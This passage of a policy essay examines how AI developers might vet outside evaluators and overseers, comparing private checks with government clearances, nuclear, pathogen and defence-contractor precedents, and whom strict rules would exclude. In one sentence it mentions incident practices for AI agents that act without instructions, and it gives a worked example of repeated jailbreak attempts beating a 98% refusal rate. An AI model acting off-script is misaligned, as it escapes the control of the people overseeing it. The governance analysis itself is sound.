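| Records available | Public records, commercial data, references and the candidate's own answers | All of these, plus FBI criminal records and, where relevant, intelligence files |
| Penalty for lying | Loss of the role, and perhaps a lawsuit | Up to five years in prison for a false statement to the government |
| Penalty for leaking | Damages for breach of contract, and up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, or 15 if the theft benefits a foreign state | Up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act, if the information concerns national defence |
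| Monitoring | Company logs, yearly forms and repeated searches | Automatic checks of official records, and a duty to report foreign contacts and travel |
| Speed | Usually days or weeks | An average of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret |
| Cost | From under $100 to several thousand dollars, paid by the company | Up to several thousand dollars, which the government normally pays for contractors, though the company pays for secure rooms and waiting staff |
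| Appeal | The right to dispute a screening firm's report, and whatever the contract adds | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal board, but little help from the courts |
| Acceptance by others | Each company decides for itself | Other agencies usually accept it, and a transfer within the Department of War takes about two days |

The heavier penalties in the row on leaking depend on what a person leaks, not on whether they hold a clearance. If an evaluator with a Top Secret clearance leaks a developer's own unclassified test of a biological weapons question, she has probably not broken the laws on classified information. The developer would have to rely on its contract and on trade-secret law, as it would with anyone else. A clearance is therefore useful evidence about the person but adds little legal protection for the company's secrets.

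A clearance review also does little to screen for commercial conflicts of interest, as the case of Judith Amsel shows. Amsel is the security researcher who had left a rival developer seven months earlier. She would list the rival as a former employer on a clearance questionnaire, and an investigator might call it to confirm the dates, but an adjudicator would have no reason to object to an American technology company. Her $40,000 of shares in one of the developer's investors wouldn't appear, because the form asks about foreign investments and unpaid debts but not ordinary American shares. SEAD-4's guideline on outside activities covers only conflicts with a person's duty to protect classified or other sensitive government information. The government covers commercial conflicts among its own officials through separate ethics laws, such as section 208.

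### The Teixeira leak

Clearances can fail, which the table does not account for. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance and maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. From 2022 he shared hundreds of pages of classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on Discord, a chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

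According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, the service's inspector general investigated the unit's compliance with security rules and its working environment separately from the criminal case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* quotes the finding that some members of the unit knew of as many as four separate instances of questionable activity. According to court filings, superiors saw the airman taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop looking into it. A few people knew more and intentionally didn't report all of it, fearing that security officials would overreact.

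The Air Force inspector general identified that silence and the unit's poor culture as primary causes of the leaks, according to Benjamin (2023) in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that supervisors didn't know Teixeira was posting the material online, and that the Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty. The inspector general also found that the unit never received the results of Teixeira's background investigation, so the people best placed to watch him didn't know what the investigators had learned.

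One leak can't show how often clearances fail. Nearly four million people are in DCSA's continuous vetting system, according to figures it gave at the same industry meeting, and nobody can count the leaks that refused clearances prevented. But the case does suggest where the weak points are. By most accounts, Teixeira wanted to impress his online friends. Intelligence files are unlikely to reveal that motive, so the government's main advantage over a private screener, its access to those files, was little use against him. The safeguards that failed were limits on what he could open and reporting by his colleagues, and a private company can run both as well as a government can.

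If a candidate has a current clearance that the company can verify, that is a reason to skip some duplicate work, such as confirming old addresses, but not to relax the company's own controls.

### Nuclear plants

Several US industries combine private decisions with government records. At nuclear power plants, the operator decides who may enter protected areas without an escort. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 73.56, requires it to consider the person's identity, recent jobs, credit history, reputation, psychological assessment and criminal record. Federal law requires the operator to send fingerprints for an FBI check, which most private employers can't get. Supervisors and colleagues must then watch for worrying changes in behaviour and report them, the same duty that Teixeira's colleagues neglected.

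When the plant refuses someone, it must explain why, let them add information and give them an impartial review. The reviewer can be another manager at the same plant, if they are independent of the first decision. This review may be adequate for a welder, but it is too weak for someone whose job is to criticise management.

If Congress authorised the same FBI check for AI developers, the check would reveal an arrest in a county that had not been searched, but not a relationship with a foreign intelligence service.

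A nuclear plant vets its workers and contractors but doesn't choose its inspectors. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the operator must give inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the commission has already checked, "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have identified themselves and followed the safety and security rules. An embedded AI evaluator does work much like an inspector's but enters on a contractor's terms, so the developer can still object to individual evaluators.

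### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

A laboratory that works with organisms such as the anthrax bacterium can't approve its own staff. Each person who needs access first goes through a federal *security risk assessment*. The FBI compares their fingerprints and personal details with government databases. A health or agriculture agency then grants or refuses approval, which lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous organisms, the laboratory must also assess the person's suitability itself and keep doing so.

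The retired virologist who might review a developer's biological tests has probably passed this assessment several times. She couldn't use her old approval to vouch for herself to the developer, because it covered her access to listed organisms at a registered laboratory and did not cover AI.

The law sets out a closed list of grounds for refusal, including a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. Most citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism are also ineligible unless they are permanent residents, a rule that has the faults of any nationality test. The closed list is still a good idea, because an official who dislikes someone's opinions must find a listed ground to refuse them. Suspicion of foreign ties is the easiest ground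 to abuse, since the evidence may be secret.

The government can also run this kind of check badly. Airport workers need a federal background check to get a badge for secure areas. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* reports that an inspector general found that some workers had received badges before their checks were complete and that some checks used inaccurate identity information.

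### Foreign-owned defence contractors

The closest precedent for outside overseers comes from defence companies with foreign owners. A foreign company that buys an American one doing classified work could use its control to obtain classified information. Under 32 CFR 117.11, the government can let the work continue if the company appoints people to keep that information from the owner. Depending on how much control the owner has, these may be outside directors who join the board or proxy holders who vote the owner's shares in its place.

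Such people must be US citizens who live in the country and hold a clearance at the same level as the company's. They must also be disinterested, meaning they have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner, unless the government agrees to an exception. The owner usually proposes candidates, and the government has to approve them.

A trustworthy person can still be a poor choice if they owe something to the party they are supposed to restrain, and the rule accounts for this. It is also strict enough that Paul Christiano would have needed an exception to join OpenAI's board, because he used to work there.

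AI companies would need to change two things before copying the proxy holder arrangement. First, the disinterest test covers only ties to the company and its owner, so a proxy holder could own shares in a competitor. Second, the government approves proxy holders, which makes sense because they protect its secrets from a shareholder. Government approval is more awkward for an AI overseer, who may have to criticise a model that the government itself uses or promotes.

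### What NSPM-11 offers

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that might give AI companies government help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the effort as voluntary.

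The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting programme under the clause, though an agency and a company could have started a vetting arrangement quietly. In related work, the NSA took a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 16 October, it and two other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but these cover AI agents that act without instructions, not people who leak.

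The memorandum defines 11 terms but not "personnel", so it is unclear whether help with personnel extends to people a company doesn't employ. Just Security reads the clause as help with vetting employees. But federal agencies routinely include contractors in the term "personnel vetting", as the Performance Accountability Council does, so an evaluator under contract could reasonably qualify. It is less clear whether a trustee or an unpaid adviser would. Since the list describes what partnerships "may include", nothing in the text stops an agency and a company from agreeing to cover them.

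Another clause tells officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. If the reserve sponsors its members for clearances, some future overseers may already be cleared. But people who advise the government on AI may also have the kind of conflict that Christiano has.

The memorandum also can't by itself give access to government files, because it requires agencies to act within existing law. Under the statute that the airport checks now rely on, for example, an agency needs a person's written consent to get their criminal records and may use them only for authorised purposes, which may not include checking a trustee for a private company. Thiergart and colleagues list classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority as possible ways for companies to get government help. For most outside overseers,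 probably only new legal authority would work.

### What a company would gain

Government help would mainly supply the intelligence that private vetting lacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that developers have been recruiting former intelligence staff, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. A former officer may be very good at interviewing candidates and spotting an odd story, but she no longer has access to the agency's files.

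The government can also connect reports that look harmless on their own. DCSA received more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts from cleared companies in the 2025 fiscal year and identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*. Cleared experts were the most common target, at 28% of incidents, and email was the most common approach. If an evaluator reports a flattering email from an unknown research institute, the developer has only that email to judge by, while DCSA may know that the same institute has written to 30 engineers.

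A rough calculation shows how much a good government file check could add. In the earlier example, an average of 0.4 of the 200 candidates were compromised, and the private check flagged about ten people, each with a 1% chance of being compromised. Suppose a file check identified half of compromised people and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the others. These rates are assumptions, and nobody outside government could measure the real ones. The file check would flag about 1.2 people on average, 0.2 of them compromised. About one flag in six would be right, which is a large improvement on the private check, but most of the people flagged would still not be compromised.

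### How the government could use it to block critics

Officials may wrongly flag someone by accident or because it suits them. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former federal cybersecurity chief who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An official who wanted to keep a critic out of an AI company could put similar pressure on the critic's whole organisation.

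The government has also clashed with an AI developer, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its systems for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told agencies to cut ties with the company, and the defense secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Anthropic has filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. An evaluator who reported that a model was unsafe for military use might reasonably worry about her next background check.

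Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, both sets vetting policy for people with access to classified information and leads the president's Super Intelligence Force (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He has good reasons to worry about espionage. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, hid a recording device in an executive conference room. But Clayton also says that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries in AI, and he could see an overseer who recommends holding back a release as an obstacle.

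The government's own AI testers have had trouble staying independent. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who say that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear officials could soften its findings to suit the industry.

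This means that a vetting arrangement shouldn't depend on officials' goodwill, though it isn't evidence that they have blocked an outside overseer. NSPM-11 offers no protection, because by its own terms it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

The pathogen rules suggest a safer design. Congress could let agencies check candidates against a short list of grounds, such as evidence of working for a foreign intelligence service. The agency would advise the outside vetting body, which would make the decision. The safeguards against a company's veto, including deadlines, appeals and published counts, should also apply to the agency's objections. The person who hears appeals would need a clearance to read the secret evidence, and someone other than the agency should appoint them. Trustees who read only summaries should be exempt from the agency's checks, since a government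 opinion on them would add little security and give officials some say over who helps choose a company's board.

### Which tiers need government help

The verdicts below assume that the material is unclassified.

| Tier and access | Is private vetting enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads a summary | Enough | A leak would help traders more than attackers, and the main concern is commercial ties, which a clearance doesn't cover |
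| 2. Reads full results of tests on weapons or hacking | Enough, if the reading is supervised | The company can remove the worst details and prevent copying, though a government file check would be worth having for the most dangerous biological results |
| 3. Queries an unreleased model | Enough with government help | Months of access could attract a foreign intelligence service, and only a government is likely to know if one is already in contact with the evaluator |
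| 4. Handles weights or source code | Not enough | One theft of the weights can't be undone, and neither a private check nor a clearance reliably finds a well-hidden agent |

The government help that tier 3 vetting needs doesn't seem to exist yet. Daniel Harper's undeclared job in the Emirates turned up in a published paper, but a better-hidden job might appear only in an intelligence file. Still, stopping all tier 3 tests until that help exists would be worse than running them at a somewhat higher risk. In the meantime, a developer can keep assignments short and supervise evaluators as if their background checks were unfinished.

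At tier 4, keeping the weights on company systems and requiring two-person approval would do more against state attackers than better vetting would. Government help would still be worthwhile for the few people who need direct access.

Whatever the table says, anyone who reads classified material needs a government clearance. If government testers classify what they find in a model, an uncleared safety committee can't read it, even if the committee is about to decide whether to release that model. A developer that joins such tests should have at least one independent overseer with a clearance, who can read the findings and tell the committee as much as the government permits. Clearances take more than six months on average, so the developer should find a sponsor for that person well before the first test.

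## Whom vetting would exclude

A developer that wants an overseer with a security clearance has to choose a US citizen. Private vetting doesn't require citizenship, but it will still exclude people who would have done the work well. Some will fail a check, and others will read the form and not apply, in which case the company may never know who they were. Frontier developers don't appear to have published figures on either group, so the best evidence comes from university science and government clearances.

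### Foreign citizens and people with family abroad

A rule against foreign citizens would exclude the most people with the least effort. According to a report in The Information, cited by Just Security, US officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but left the idea out of a June 2026 executive order because the industry objected.

Opponents of such rules often point out that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad. The figure comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which compiled three lists of the top 100 US-based researchers, ranked by AI papers published between 2010 and 2021, by citations, and by h-index, a score that rewards having many well-cited papers. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. Using CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, CSET classed at least 152 of them as foreign-born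 or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India.

The 70% figure counts experts educated abroad, so it doesn't show how many a citizenship rule would exclude. An American with a doctorate from Oxford could be counted. CSET had no citizenship data, and it thinks most of the 152 arrived before 2010, so many have probably become citizens. The list also favours senior academics, whereas someone good at breaking safeguards may be 28 and have published almost nothing. The figure is better evidence that many experts have family abroad.

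MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The share of top researchers worldwide with first degrees from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Among those working in the United States in 2022, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* notes that this method misses people who grew up in China but took their first degree in the United States.

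Just Security quotes newer figures, in which 38% of researchers at leading conferences in 2024 studied in China and 72% of China-educated researchers work in the United States. These match "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a site called MacroPolo Archive. They look unreliable, and the older MacroPolo figures are safer. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47% where the tracker gives 38%. The site also claims to have identified every author of about 9,100 papers but counts only 4,622 researchers, although AI papers usually have several authors.

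People with relatives abroad can be excluded even if no rule mentions them, because adjudicators have an incentive to refuse them. An adjudicator who admits someone with a brother in Tehran will be questioned if a leak follows, but nobody can find out whether an applicant who was refused would have leaked. The same incentive applies to professional contacts. CSET found that 82 of the 217 leading researchers in its sample had written at least one paper with someone based in China, and that researchers with American backgrounds also collaborated with China more than with any other country. A screener who treated every co-author in China as a warning would therefore flag 38% of the sample.

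### People who won't fill in the form

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme to stop Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics were about failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications rather than spying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year after his arrest, but by then his laboratory had closed and his research group had scattered.

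Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022, just as the Initiative was formally ending:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers;
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States;
- 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.

Of the 445 people who intended to avoid grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion.

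Frightened people were probably more likely to answer the survey. Xie and colleagues warn that this and other biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect, though two similar surveys had consistent results. The Initiative also wasn't the only reason respondents felt unsafe, since 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

Few researchers acted on the thought of leaving, at least in AI. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. But emigrating is a much bigger step than declining an advisory role. Almost all the respondents who still planned to apply for federal grants said they relied on them for their research. Hardly any scientists need a role overseeing an AI company, so those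 who are frightened can more easily turn one down.

Questions about conduct can also put people off. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, investigated undeclared foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that scientists who had worked with China afterwards published less in the life sciences, and that their work had less impact. In 12 interviews, about half of them with scientists of Chinese heritage, most people were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Judging people by their contacts instead of their nationality is fairer, but a company that does so may still lose people who have done nothing wrong and don't want to explain themselves.

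A private vetting form should be less frightening than a federal one, because an honest mistake on it can't lead to a federal prosecution for misleading the government. Government help with vetting could remove that advantage. A check against intelligence files would be most useful at tier 3, where evaluators query unreleased models, but it could also deter the people who best remember the China Initiative.

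Other people refuse on principle. An academic may object to giving a company her bank statements when her job is to criticise that company.

### People with debts, convictions or past drug use

Checks on debts and criminal records can fall more heavily on some racial groups even if nobody intends it. ClearanceJobs' *Report Asks Questions About Bias in the Clearance Process* (2023) explains how this could happen in government clearances. Minority applicants are more likely to have a criminal record, and pay gaps make them more likely to have money problems they must report.

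RAND has studied the risk of bias twice but couldn't measure it. *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2021) examines barriers for Black Americans. Besides finances, drugs and criminal records, it identifies three errors of judgment: favouring people like oneself, looking for evidence that fits a first impression, and judging a person by the average of their group. RAND couldn't test whether these errors affected decisions because the clearance process doesn't record race. *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023) adds that investigators can often infer race, gender or sexual orientation from an applicant's documents.

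The best available test found no clear bias. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON’s Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) matched security records to demographic data for 976,858 people connected with the US Department of the Navy between 2017 and 2019. Of the 420,600 whose eligibility came up for a decision, about 0.5% had a clearance denied or revoked, and the rate was almost the same for every racial group. Among service members, it was 0.56% for people who weren't US citizens at birth and 0.52% for those who were. The one exception was that Native American women were somewhat more likely than white women to have at least one negative outcome, such as a suspension or reported security incident.

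These results cover only people who applied. Lo and colleagues suggest that enlistment standards and the clearance guidelines discourage people with debts or drug offences from applying, which would make the remaining applicants look alike. They didn't study how long each group waited, although delays can exclude people too. Government Executive's *Is the Security Clearance Process Keeping Diverse Candidates from Fed Jobs?* (2022) reported that US intelligence officials were reviewing delays for the tenth of applicants who waited longest.

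The Navy result is only modestly reassuring about private vetting. Lo and colleagues think the clearance process may have avoided bias because it follows written guidelines, hides race from most decision-makers and requires legal review before a refusal. A company that lets its head of security decide by instinct has none of these protections.

Vetting can also exclude people with useful skills. Someone convicted at 19 of breaking into a university's network may now be very good at finding weaknesses in safeguards. The company should discuss the conviction with the candidate but give more weight to 15 years of reliable confidential work. Past cannabis use is even weaker evidence against a candidate, and most companies have no good reason to ask about it.

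### People with ties to the companies, and their critics

Conflict-of-interest rules exclude people for the work that made them experts. In September 2022, 34% of CSET's 217 researchers worked only in industry and another 14% worked in both industry and academia. Google and Microsoft alone had employed about a quarter of the group over the previous decade. Counting grants as conflicts would exclude more people, because a rule against "support from AI companies" could exclude a professor whose student once received $5,000 of free computing.

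Critics face the added risk that management will call them a security problem. Journalists are more likely to exclude themselves, because a reporter who signs a non-disclosure agreement can't write about what she sees. If she later publishes a similar story based on another source, she may have to prove that she didn't break the agreement. Few reporters would accept that, and their editors would probably object. Academics who need to publish have a milder version of the same problem.

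### How three rules can empty a pool

Suppose 60 people have the skills to oversee a developer's work, and the developer adopts three rules. All the percentages are assumptions:

- only US citizens may apply, which removes 40% of the 60 and leaves 36;
- nobody may hold shares in AI developers or their large investors, which removes 35% of the rest and leaves about 23;
- nobody may have worked for a frontier developer or taken its grants in the past two years, which removes half of those and leaves about 12.

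Each rule has a respectable purpose, and none removes more than half of the people it is applied to, but together they remove four-fifths of the pool, leaving 12 of the original 60. Twelve people are enough to fill a panel of five, but they may include too few specialists in a given field. If ten of the original 60 were biologists, the company should expect only about two to remain, and either of them could be unavailable.

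The result depends heavily on whether the rules exclude the same people. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so many people who recently worked at a developer will also have barred holdings. The table's rows on overlap are based on the assumption that 18 of the 36 citizens have recent ties to a developer and that 35% have barred holdings.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Experts left |
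|---|---|---|
| None | 60 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.50 | About 12 |
| Every citizen with barred holdings also has recent ties | 36 − 18 | 18 |
| No citizen has both | 36 − 12.6 − 18 | About 5 |
| Recent ties lead to recusal instead of exclusion | 60 × 0.60 × 0.65 | About 23 |
| Individual checks replace the citizenship rule and exclude 1 in 20 foreign citizens | 58.8 × 0.65 × 0.50 | About 19 |
| The company uses both recusal and individual checks | 58.8 × 0.65 | About 38 |

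Allowing recusal nearly doubles the pool, to 23 people, but about half of them could do only part of the job. The developer should therefore count how many people could take part in each decision, not just how many could join.

### Independence and expertise

The 12 people left under all three rules would also tend to know less about how frontier developers work. Suppose the developer tells them that its model refused a dangerous request 98% of the time. Someone who has built such tests would ask how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A panel that doesn't think to ask has to rely on the developer to explain the result. Even if its members had no ties to the company, they would depend on it more than a panel with one well-informed former employee would.

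Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be independent and have deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance. Few individuals meet all these requirements. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could fill the gaps by subcontracting work or forming consortia. Vetting would then need to assess the independence and expertise of the whole team as well as each member.

Retired defence and intelligence officials would satisfy all three rules more easily than most AI researchers. They are citizens, are used to keeping secrets, and in many cases have never worked for an AI company. They would be valuable on a panel that reviews protection against foreign spies. But a panel of five people from the same few agencies may share blind spots. They might pay too little attention to harms that involve no enemy, such as a chatbot that feeds a lonely teenager's delusions, or agree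 too readily that a finding should stay secret. If all five approved a release, the public might take that as five separate judgments when it was closer to one. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens on AI safety panels, so the concern justifies mixing backgrounds but not excluding former officials.

### Whether exclusion is the point

Defenders of strict rules can reply that vetting is useless if it never excludes anyone, and that a single theft of model weights could do more harm than a dozen good advisers could prevent. This is a good argument for refusing someone who lied about a foreign job. It is weaker when a rule excludes a whole category of people, because almost all of them are honest.

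To weigh the citizenship rule, suppose 1 in 500 US citizens and 1 in 100 foreign citizens in the pool are compromised. The second rate is deliberately high, which favors the rule. A panel of five drawn at random from all 60 experts would have about a 2.6% chance of including a compromised person. If the company drew only from citizens, the chance would fall to about 1%. That is a real improvement, but the company would give up 24 experts, probably all of them honest.

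A company might reasonably accept that trade-off for people who handle model weights. For advisers who read test results on a company computer in a closed room, the same 1.6 percentage points provide much less protection, because a compromised adviser could take so little away. Supervised reading would also limit what a compromised American could leak, which a citizenship rule would not.

The holdings rule is different because it is meant to get people to sell their shares, not to exclude them. If it excludes 35% of the people it applies to, the company should ask why they aren't selling.

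### Ways to lose fewer people

Selling shares can mean a large tax bill, and shares in a private company may have no buyer. If the developer helps with the cost of selling, it creates a new financial tie to someone who is about to judge it. It would be better for several developers to pay into a fund and for someone else to decide who gets help. Even then, a former employee might not feel neutral about the company if its share price tripled after she sold.

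People who aren't allowed to see everything can stay on a panel if their access is restricted. Brundage and colleagues mention sharing certain information with only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The other members then have to trust the colleagues who read it, which is acceptable if those colleagues understand the material. But if the panel's only virologist is a Chinese citizen and export rules bar her from reading the pages about viruses, the panel loses her judgment where it needs it most, even though her name can still appear on the report. The company should add a second virologist who is allowed to read those pages or say in the report which parts she didn't see.

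A mixed panel could combine recent lab staff, academics, former officials and people with no ties to the industry. The members with ties will often know the most, so they may lead the discussion even if they can't vote. To limit their influence, they could answer technical questions in writing and leave the other members to draft the conclusions. This takes longer, which is a serious problem when evaluators get two weeks' notice. A larger panel also has more people who could leak information.

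Vetting by a trusted third party would most help people who don't want the company to know about their private lives, since the third party wouldn't share their forms with the company. It could also collect the data that RAND found missing from clearances. Beaghley and colleagues suggest asking applicants to volunteer demographic details for an independent analysis separate from the investigation. One developer would have too few candidates to reveal a pattern, but combining data from several developers over several years might be enough.

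The body would then hold records of the debts, family ties and travel plans of overseers across the industry. A foreign intelligence service would badly want those records, because they would show whom to approach and how. The body should therefore delete most of them once the period for appeals ends, though that would make it harder to investigate an overseer who later leaked information.
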